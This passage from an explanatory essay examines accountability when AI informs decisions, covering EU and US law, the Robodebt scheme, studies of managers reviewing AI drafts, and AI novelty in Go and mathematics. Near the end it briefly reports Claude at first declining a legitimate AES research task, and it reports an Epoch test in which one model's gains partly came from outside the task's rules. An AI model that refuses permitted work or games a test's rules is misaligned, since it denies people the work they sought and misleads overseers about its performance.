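| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

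Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so as worded Article 86 already applies. It may have little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, also exempts high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

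If the appliance company used a new AI system in 2028 to choose which workers to dismiss, each dismissed worker could use Article 86 to ask what part the system had played. They could not use it to ask about the decision to close the toaster line, because business strategy is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### American credit law and the duties of directors

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

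The official commentary on Regulation B also requires these reasons to match the factors the lender actually used. If the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age counted against the applicant. The rule therefore requires faithful reasons but no justification, the reverse of what Babic and colleagues think people are owed.

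Faithful reasons are hard to extract from a complex model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders could not use this difficulty as an excuse for failing to give them. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from guidance.

The main rules for strategic decisions are in company law. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, so Ada, General Atlantic's AI adviser, could not join a board there. Delaware directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. Because the provision on experts refers to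 a "person", it is an uncertain defence for a board that relied directly on an AI's output.

An Australian case suggests that a board cannot rely entirely on work it has not examined. In 2007 the directors of the property group Centro approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Staff had prepared the accounts and auditors had checked them, but the Federal Court ruled in 2011 that the directors still had to read and understand them. The court did not accept the volume of paperwork as an excuse. A board that approved a closure because an AI recommended it, without understanding the main assumptions behind the recommendation, would be in a similarly weak position.

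Courts usually won't second-guess even a disastrous business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company, so dismissed workers have to rely on employment law. In Britain, an employer that plans to make 120 people redundant at one site must give their representatives its reasons in writing and begin consulting them at least 45 days before the first dismissal.

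### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. He spent more than C$1,600 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto, but the airline refused his claim. Its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

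Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

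The Air Canada case shows that the law can hold a company liable without finding an employee to blame. The airline chose the chatbot, could have tested it and had the money to pay, while the call-centre staff had done nothing wrong. However, the ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave wrong information rather than deciding a claim. The chatbot was also probably much simpler than today's language models.

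### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is often cited in arguments about AI, although it did not use AI. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It combined data matching, automated letters and one calculation that anyone could follow.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a figure for the year. The scheme divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight:

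assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26.

A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The formula would average her earnings over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed A$13,000. If she could not disprove this with old payslips or bank statements, the government would demand money she did not owe. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

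Officials could explain how they calculated the debts but could not justify them, because the law did not allow them to establish a debt from an average alone. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, repeatedly ruled that such debts had no proper basis. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher court, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method. It conceded only in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court.

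By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It repaid or cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then a further A$475 million in a 2025 settlement. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. The next year the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but could no longer discipline those who had left.

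Robodebt is strong evidence against assuming that people who can justify a decision properly will do so. The scheme's ministers, senior officials and lawyers all had posts or reputations to lose, but for four years that risk did not stop it. The most useful safeguards were a tribunal member with no stake in the scheme and a court whose orders the government had to obey, both outside the department. An AI version might have been worse, because the fault in a complex model would have been harder to see than the fault in a division by 26.

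### What people want from the person who decides

Many people who received a Robodebt letter wanted to tell someone what had really happened. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) reported a similar wish among 60 people who took part in workshops in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States in late 2019. In three-hour sessions, groups discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and assisting the police. They had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that offered more explanation, oversight or chance of appeal.

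Participants valued explanations largely for what they could do with them. An explanation could expose a mistake in the data, provide grounds for an appeal or show an applicant how to do better next time. Participants often cared less about explanations they could not use. Many put accuracy first when the decision concerned a stroke, and a Finnish participant remarked that a good explanation is little consolation to someone already in a coffin. One British participant thought that in hiring, the company would want accuracy and the applicant would want an explanation.

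They also wanted to be able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria, even when the data are correct and the rule has been properly applied. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability". An American participant gave the example of a family that can't pay its medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. A British participant wanted to be able to offer an employer a month's trial in place of a missing qualification.

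Some participants even valued human inconsistency, because a second call to a credit card company might reach someone more sympathetic. A few preferred a less accurate system because they expected its decisions to be easier to overturn. The participants' examples tend to leave out the drawbacks of this flexibility, which favours people who are confident, articulate or well connected and allows prejudice as well as mercy. Organisations adopted fixed rules partly to prevent such favouritism and prejudice.

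The study was small, its scenarios were hypothetical, and several of its researchers worked for Google, which develops such systems. It also predates chatbots that can discuss someone's circumstances at length. Most participants thought of AI as rigid and unable to weigh anything outside its criteria, which is much less true now. A language model can take the medical bills into account and draft a case for leniency, but it can grant an exception only if the organisation has given it that power. The same is true of a call-centre worker, so someone who wants to argue may be little better off with a sympathetic person who can only read out the computer's decision than with a machine.

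## Does a person who signs off still check the decision and own it?

Organisations often try to keep people in control of decisions by having someone approve what the AI produces. Suppose an AI drafts the whole plan for closing the toaster line, and the operations director has an afternoon to read it before she signs. Her signature makes her answerable for the plan, but it doesn't show that she looked for mistakes or could defend the closure without reading from the draft. The European rules on human oversight depend on reviewers checking and understanding what they approve.

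### When having to answer for a judgment improves it

People don't always check a decision more carefully when they expect to have to justify it. The psychologists Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can weaken a bias, strengthen it or do nothing. People tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience also needs to be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be interested in how people reach their judgment rather than in a particular outcome.

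Under these conditions, people cannot simply say what they know their audience wants to hear, or spend their effort defending a position they have already taken, which *Making better decisions in groups* calls "defensive bolstering". Tetlock said in an interview in Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the helpful ones take patience to design.

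The operations director's situation meets few of the conditions. She knows the chief executive wants the toasters gone. She reads the draft's conclusion before forming her own, and once she has signed it, she has a reason to defend it.

Firms can hold people to account for following a good process or for getting good results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that accountability for process usually worked better in the laboratory. It made people search more thoroughly for information, judge probabilities more accurately and put less money into failing projects. But the experimenters rarely told participants what they considered a good process, so participants had to find one that any critic would accept. Most firms do tell their staff, so an employee can satisfy the auditors by following the standard procedure, even if it is a poor one. "A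 manager reviewed the AI's draft" could easily become such a procedure.

An experiment in *Do the Right Thing* supports this worry. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information that the people they answered to would accept, instead of the most accurate information. Judging people by results punishes bad luck, but Patil and colleagues think it can encourage staff to look for better methods than the official one.

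### Managers and an AI called ALEX-3

The most direct evidence on managers who sign off AI work comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work for the research arm of BCG, a consulting firm. They surveyed 1,261 mostly US-based managers in human resources and finance. Of the managers surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks by themselves) on an organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what.

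Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and a monthly performance review. It matches invoices to purchase orders, asks suppliers for missing documents and recommends whether to pay. A human manager has to approve each payment before it goes out.

In January 2026, 813 of the managers took part in an experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. A third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who also reported to them. The documents were the same whichever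 author was named.

The label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers found about 41% of the errors when they believed a tool had produced the documents, and almost exactly as many under the other two labels. That rate is discouraging because these were experienced managers who regularly review such documents, although they had little time. Their average confidence in signing off was still about 3.5 on a five-point scale.

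Wiles and colleagues did find differences among the managers whose organisations already list AI agents on a chart. The table shows what changed when the documents came from an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool".

| Outcome | No AI on chart: "tool" | Change with "AI employee" | AI on chart: "tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
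| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for further review when asking could cost them | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The F1 score combines recall, the share of the real errors that a manager found, with precision, the share of the flagged passages that really were errors:

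F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, her precision is 70%, her recall is 35% and her F1 score is 0.47. The widely quoted figure of 16% is the fall in the F1 score. The share of errors found fell slightly more, by about 19%, from 37 in every 100 to 30.

The share of managers who requested further review rose by 44%, from 50% to 72%. Matthew Kropp, one of the co-authors, describes this as "passing the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, a report for Fortune. A kinder reading is that many of these managers were right to ask. Nearly every manager wanted a second reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with one. Managers now gained reward tickets by asking for review if they had found fewer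 than half of the errors, and lost tickets by asking if they had found more. Those who checked ALEX-3's work in firms with AI on the chart had found only about 30% on average, so many of them stood to gain tickets by asking. They checked less well, but the label made their requests match their performance more often, by about 17 percentage points.

### How far the subgroup result can be trusted

A difference that appears in only part of a sample needs extra caution, because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find one by chance. The trial's public registration (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team planned this comparison in advance.

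The subgroup was also small. Only 713 managers submitted marked-up documents, and if 23% of them came from firms with AI on the chart, about 55 saw each label. The label's effect on the F1 score differed by 0.084 between the two kinds of firm, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.16. The evidence that responsibility shifted is even weaker, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

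The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had only recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, so they may have credited ALEX-3 with a longer record. But the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers in the same firms showed no similar drop when they checked Alex's work.

Some evidence supports the result. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by industry, firm size and how often they used AI, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the July 2026 version of the paper still gives 16% for this subgroup, but that version appears to be a new write-up of the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication.

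Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show that putting an AI on the chart causes it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the firms had chosen whether to list AI agents on their charts. Those that did were larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and their managers who took part were more junior. The finding is best treated as a plausible warning for firms that already have AI "employees".

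Popular summaries have applied this finding too broadly. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that people found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that the figure applies to a subgroup. Rogelberg's report also describes the effect as applying to everyone who saw the AI employee label.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who managers feel is responsible for a mistake and who the organisation can hold responsible. One manager they interviewed accepted that nobody would give an AI a bad performance review or withhold its bonus, but still thought a mistake was "on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

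Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to approve a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager who relies on Kevin keeps her formal authority but gives away much of her real authority. The same happens when she relies on a trusted human subordinate, but the subordinate can also take on some of the responsibility, whereas nobody holds any responsibility she assigns to Kevin.

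In the firms that had AI on the organisation chart, managers gave the AI about 19 of 100 points of responsibility when they thought of it as a tool, and about 27 when they thought of it as an employee. They therefore already gave a tool some responsibility, and the employee label seems to have increased its share. Vague instructions may also shift responsibility away from people. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people feel less answerable for AI-assisted judgments if the policy does not state who has to check them.

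The wedge is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which an operator takes the blame for something she could not control. With the wedge, a manager who could have caught a mistake feels that the machine is partly responsible for it. One firm can have both problems. Its managers may be less careful with a budget because Kevin drafted it, and the firm may then dismiss one of them when the budget turns out to be wrong.

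### Approving takes less work than objecting

Psychologists usually explain automation bias by people's wish to save mental effort. A reviewer who agrees with the AI can move on, while one who disagrees often has to say what the right answer is.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people in the United States. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the mistakes. Everyone saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect, but half also had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

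Having to supply corrections made people less willing to object. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. Neither score is far above the 57% a person would have scored by rejecting everything, since four of the seven figures that counted were wrong.

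Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of basic pay of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so an early run of mistakes did not make people more watchful. Beck and colleagues suspect that most participants were already trying hard and that the task was difficult. If so, making reviewers more accountable would not have helped much either.

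Participants caught some kinds of mistake far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen. The worst mistakes in a closure plan are probably of this last kind. The operations director would notice a wrong date, but she might miss that the forecast counts the toaster line's floor space as a saving when the coffee machines will need it.

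People who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate. This finding is less secure than the others because fewer than half of the participants had answered the questions about their attitudes. The sceptics did, however, reject more of the correct figures.

A reviewer doesn't have to be biased or lazy to stop checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker bears the effort of checking, but the employer bears most of the cost of mistakes, so a perfectly rational worker may check too little. In a much simplified version, a reviewer checks only if

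*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the work contains a mistake, *d* is the chance that checking will find it, *L* is what an undetected mistake costs the reviewer, and *c* is what checking costs her.

Suppose a manager values the effort of checking a budget at $20, checking finds 80% of mistakes, and each undetected mistake takes $1,000 off her bonus. If 5% of the AI's budgets contain a mistake, checking saves her $40 on average, so she checks, and 1% of budgets go out with a mistake. The firm then buys a better AI that makes mistakes in only 2% of budgets. Checking now saves her only $16, so she stops, and 2% of budgets go out with a mistake, twice as many as with the worse AI. If each undetected mistake costs the firm $50,000, the firm would want her to check in both cases.

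In the full model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a tiny difference in how well two workers can check may lead one to review carefully and the other to stop reviewing. AI then improves the first worker's work but may degrade the second's, even if it makes success on the basic task more likely.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An organisation might have the AI explain its recommendations to make them easier to check. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) with 200 people who estimated prices with an AI's advice. Some also saw which features of the item had influenced the AI's estimate, the kind of explanation that LIME provides. The researchers counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

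The explanations had opposing effects on harmful switches. They made the AI seem more transparent, which helped people resist wrong advice. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both reactions were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on helpful switches. They controlled who saw an explanation but not how much each person then trusted the AI, so the links between trust, responsibility and bad decisions are less certain than a direct experimental result. If those links hold, an explanation can widen the accountability wedge, as a job title may.

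In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true, some with the help of a language model's explanations. The explanations improved accuracy on average, by about as much as passages from relevant documents did, and people who had them worked faster. But when an explanation was wrong, people did significantly worse than those with no help. Today's models make far fewer factual mistakes, which should raise average accuracy, but the mistakes that remain can still mislead a reviewer.

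Changing the form of the supporting material may not help people check decisions much by itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI's answers about articles, with 54 people using each. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 86%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the aids, so accuracy could well be lower in an office, where a busy manager is free to ignore such material.

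### When approval is more than a signature

Some people pass on AI work that they could not defend. The software company Glean surveyed 6,000 people who work on computers in the United States, Britain and Australia for a June 2026 report. According to Confluence (2026), a newsletter about AI and leadership, 69% of those who used AI admitted to practices ranging from delivering work they could not explain to passing on work they believed was wrong. Glean sells AI software to employers, and the figure combines minor lapses with serious ones, so it is a poor guide to how often organisations make important decisions that nobody can defend.

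A decision that a person signs off is still justified if she has her own reasons for it. As Babic and colleagues argue, she need not know how the AI arrived at it. But the operations director would have to know the forecast's assumptions about coffee machine sales, and why the company should accept a gain of $25,000 a year for each job lost. She would also need the time to find grounds for refusing and the power to refuse. A good test is whether she can answer a question that the draft doesn't cover. For example, a director who had only skimmed the plan couldn't tell a workers' representative why the company can't retrain the toaster staff to make coffee machines.

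For routine work, the firm has to justify decisions by the system's record of accuracy, because a clerk who approves 300 invoices a day can't have separate reasons for each one. The manager who chose the system and tracks its mistakes can give this justification better than the clerk can. The clerk's approval then adds little, and it may do harm if it leads others to assume somebody has checked.

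The closure plan has no such record. If the operations director can only tell the board that the AI recommended closure and she saw nothing wrong with it, the board can hold her responsible, but the 120 workers get no better justification than if the AI had closed the line by itself.

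## Can an AI find a good choice that experts did not expect?

The other advantage people are said to have over AI is that they can make choices nobody expected. A random draw can do that too, so the claim matters only for good choices that experts would have missed. Felin and Holweg make the fullest case that AI cannot find such choices in *Theory Is All You Need*.

### The argument that novelty needs a theory

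In outline, Felin and Holweg argue as follows:

1. An AI system learns from data about the past and rates as likely whatever resembles those data.
2. A really new idea has no support in past data and often contradicts them.
3. The system will therefore rate a new idea as unlikely or wrong.
4. People can believe in such an idea anyway if they have a theory of what would cause it to work. The theory tells them which experiments to run, and the experiments produce the missing data.
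5. AI has no such theories, so it cannot produce anything really new.

They call the gap between what someone believes and what the existing data support a "data-belief asymmetry". Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away, and decades of crashes supported this pessimism. The Wright brothers flew that December. They had reasoned that a flying machine needed lift, propulsion and control, and had worked on each separately. When their early gliders produced less lift than they expected from the published tables, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings.

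A second example, from Felin's contribution to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, is imaginary. Suppose someone had trained a language model in 1633 on every scientific text then in existence, and asked it about Galileo's claim that the Earth moves round the Sun. Felin says the model would have called the idea delusional, because that was the view in most of its texts.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have since built something similar. Each of their Ranke-4B models learns only from texts written before a cutoff date between 1913 and 1946. Felin says these models can only restate the beliefs of their time, but he gives no test results to support this. Ranke-4B is also tiny by current standards, so its failure would be weak evidence that a large model would fail.

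The Galileo example assumes that the model can only count opinions. The texts available in 1633 also included Kepler's tables of 1627, which predicted the planets' positions much more accurately than older tables. A system that could compare predictions with observations would have had a reason to favour the minority view.

### Search and recombination

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, replies in the same collection that people also learn only from the past. He thinks AI can make up for weak judgment by searching through a huge number of options. Chess and Go programs combine a rough estimate of how good a position is with a search through enormous numbers of moves, and a firm's system could likewise evaluate millions of pairings of business models and markets. In a study Csaszar co-wrote, experienced investors rated a language model's business plans higher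 on average than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. The ratings show that the plans appealed to investors, but not whether the plans surprised them or would make money.

Felin argues that there are far too many combinations of elements to search them all. Ten elements can be chosen from a list of 1,000 in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, and a computer that evaluated a million of these a second would need about 8 billion years to finish. Someone or something therefore has to pick out the few worth trying. Felin thinks that people do this with a theory, whereas AI can only follow past associations between the elements.

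Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School questions whether novelty is as pure as Felin suggests. He argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of other people's research and failures. Lakhani cites a 2024 study he worked on, in which people working with AI produced more valuable and workable ideas than a human crowd. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, cites the same study among several that found language models' ideas less novel than people's. Both can be right, because an idea can be useful without being very new. These experiments used much weaker models than today's.

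### Move 37

Go provides a well-documented case of a good move that experts did not expect. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. An observer who expected human-like play and shared this estimate would have received about 13.3 bits of surprise.

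AlphaGo could make this estimate because part of it had learned to imitate human games. It played the move anyway because its search, and what it had learned from playing against itself, suggested that the move would help it win. An AI can therefore recognise that a choice is very unlike past ones and still make it, as long as it doesn't choose by resemblance to the past alone. People can do this too. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had also estimated had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

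Human players then changed how they played. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choices. They counted a move as novel if it had not appeared earlier in their data. After superhuman programs arrived, the professionals' decisions improved significantly, and novel moves became more common and more closely associated with good play.

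A natural experiment suggests that AI caused the players' improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate study in which Shin's team looked at professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

Many of the "novel" moves were probably new only to people. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games and found that players' choices had become more like those of an AlphaGo-like program, with a steep rise in similarity after such a program became public in 2017. An unusual move that a player copies from a machine is new compared with past human games, but it may not surprise an opponent who trained with the same machine.

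People can learn some of the ideas these programs use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats move 37 as an example of knowledge found only in a machine. The researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more of the positions that used those ideas.

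AI is now so much stronger at Go than the best human players that they can only learn from it. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A person rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### Hard to find, but not unexpected

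Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics is more open, and in 2026 AI solved many of its famous problems. Some of the solutions were extremely hard to find but not unexpected.

Linear programming is a method for choosing the best quantities within fixed limits. An appliance company might use it to decide how many toasters and coffee machines to make each week, given its steel, labour and floor space. The permitted plans form a shape with flat faces, called a polyhedron, and a best plan lies at one of its corners. A standard technique, the simplex method, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it can no longer improve the plan.

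In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions are always at most *n* − *d* edges apart. For a cube the limit is 6 − 3 = 3 edges, which is the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that some shapes exceed the limit. The "polynomial Hirsch conjecture" remained open, which is that the distance can exceed *n* − *d* but grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* and *d*.

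In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried and failed to prove or disprove the conjecture. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI's disproof, along with a version for Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was no great surprise. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true, others had expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. For someone who gave each side an even chance, the answer carried 1 bit of information, as much as a coin toss. Huiberts was not surprised that AI found it either, because AI companies' progress through the field had made this seem inevitable. The result also has little practical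 use, because the smallest shape in the disproof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and commercial software already uses tricks that the conjecture does not account for.

OpenAI also released a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming. Researchers had known since 1979 how to solve these problems efficiently, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. In the new algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The mathematician Stephen Smale had put the question of whether such an algorithm exists on a 1998 list of problems for the 21st century, so experts knew what they were looking for.

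A similar case is the attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model called Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

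Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Two copies of the model looked into the idea. One dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the result, according to The Hacker News (2026).

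Experts had missed this particular symmetry, but finding a weakness in a candidate was less surprising. The competition exists to expose weak candidates, and researchers had already broken an earlier one, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic itself calls the result expected.

### Results that went against expert opinion

Other results did contradict what most experts believed. On 16 October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a Lean version of the proof was ready a day later. The hypothesis concerned logical formulas whose variables can each be true or false. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible combinations of values. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time needed to find a combination that makes the formula true must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar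 refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that hundreds of papers relied on it.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* describes the hypothesis as long believed to be true. In 2019, Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT who was more sceptical than many, gave it a 70% chance of being true. The disproof therefore carried 1.7 bits of information for him, and would have carried 4.3 bits for a colleague who was 95% sure of the hypothesis.

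The closest parallel to the Galileo example is a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a flat sheet. Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that an OpenAI model found a better one in May 2026. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had thought far-fetched for a question about points on a plane.

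The mathematician Thomas Bloom said people had missed the solution because they would have had to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, carry his construction over into number theory, and know a specialised branch of that field. The model did all of this even though the texts it was trained on favoured Erdős's view. Felin thinks a model trained in 1633 could not have gone against its training texts in this way.

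The result supports Lakhani's view, because the tools were decades old and only their use was new. It is also harder to dismiss as brute force. So is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's Claude Fable found in July 2026, when the conjecture had been open for 87 years. In Lidovky.cz's *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha says that searching every possibility would not have worked, so the solution must have involved some insight.

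Models can still defer to accepted opinion. Anthropic also asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude would not work on the problem, saying that experts had studied AES so thoroughly that nothing easy was left to find. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and later refused to let it switch to another cipher. Three days after the last of these prompts, Claude found an idea that made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The researcher supplied the belief that the search was worth continuing, but none of the mathematics. Felin and Holweg could fairly claim this as an example of a person holding a belief that the data did not support. However, he conveyed that belief in only a few sentences, which another program could send.

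Mathematics also does not test part of their argument, because a proof needs no new facts about the world. The Wright brothers, however, had to find out how air behaves, and a company has to find out what customers will do.

### A training method that AI failed to find

AI research is closer to the Wright brothers' problem, because nobody can prove in advance that a new way of training a model will work. Researchers have to train a model and see. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to match a recent human discovery. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

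Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to carry out the whole project, from the first idea to the final analysis. Neither had seen the SDPO paper, and neither could use the internet.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded score increases that came from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. At that rate, if SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's method would raise it to 51.5. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

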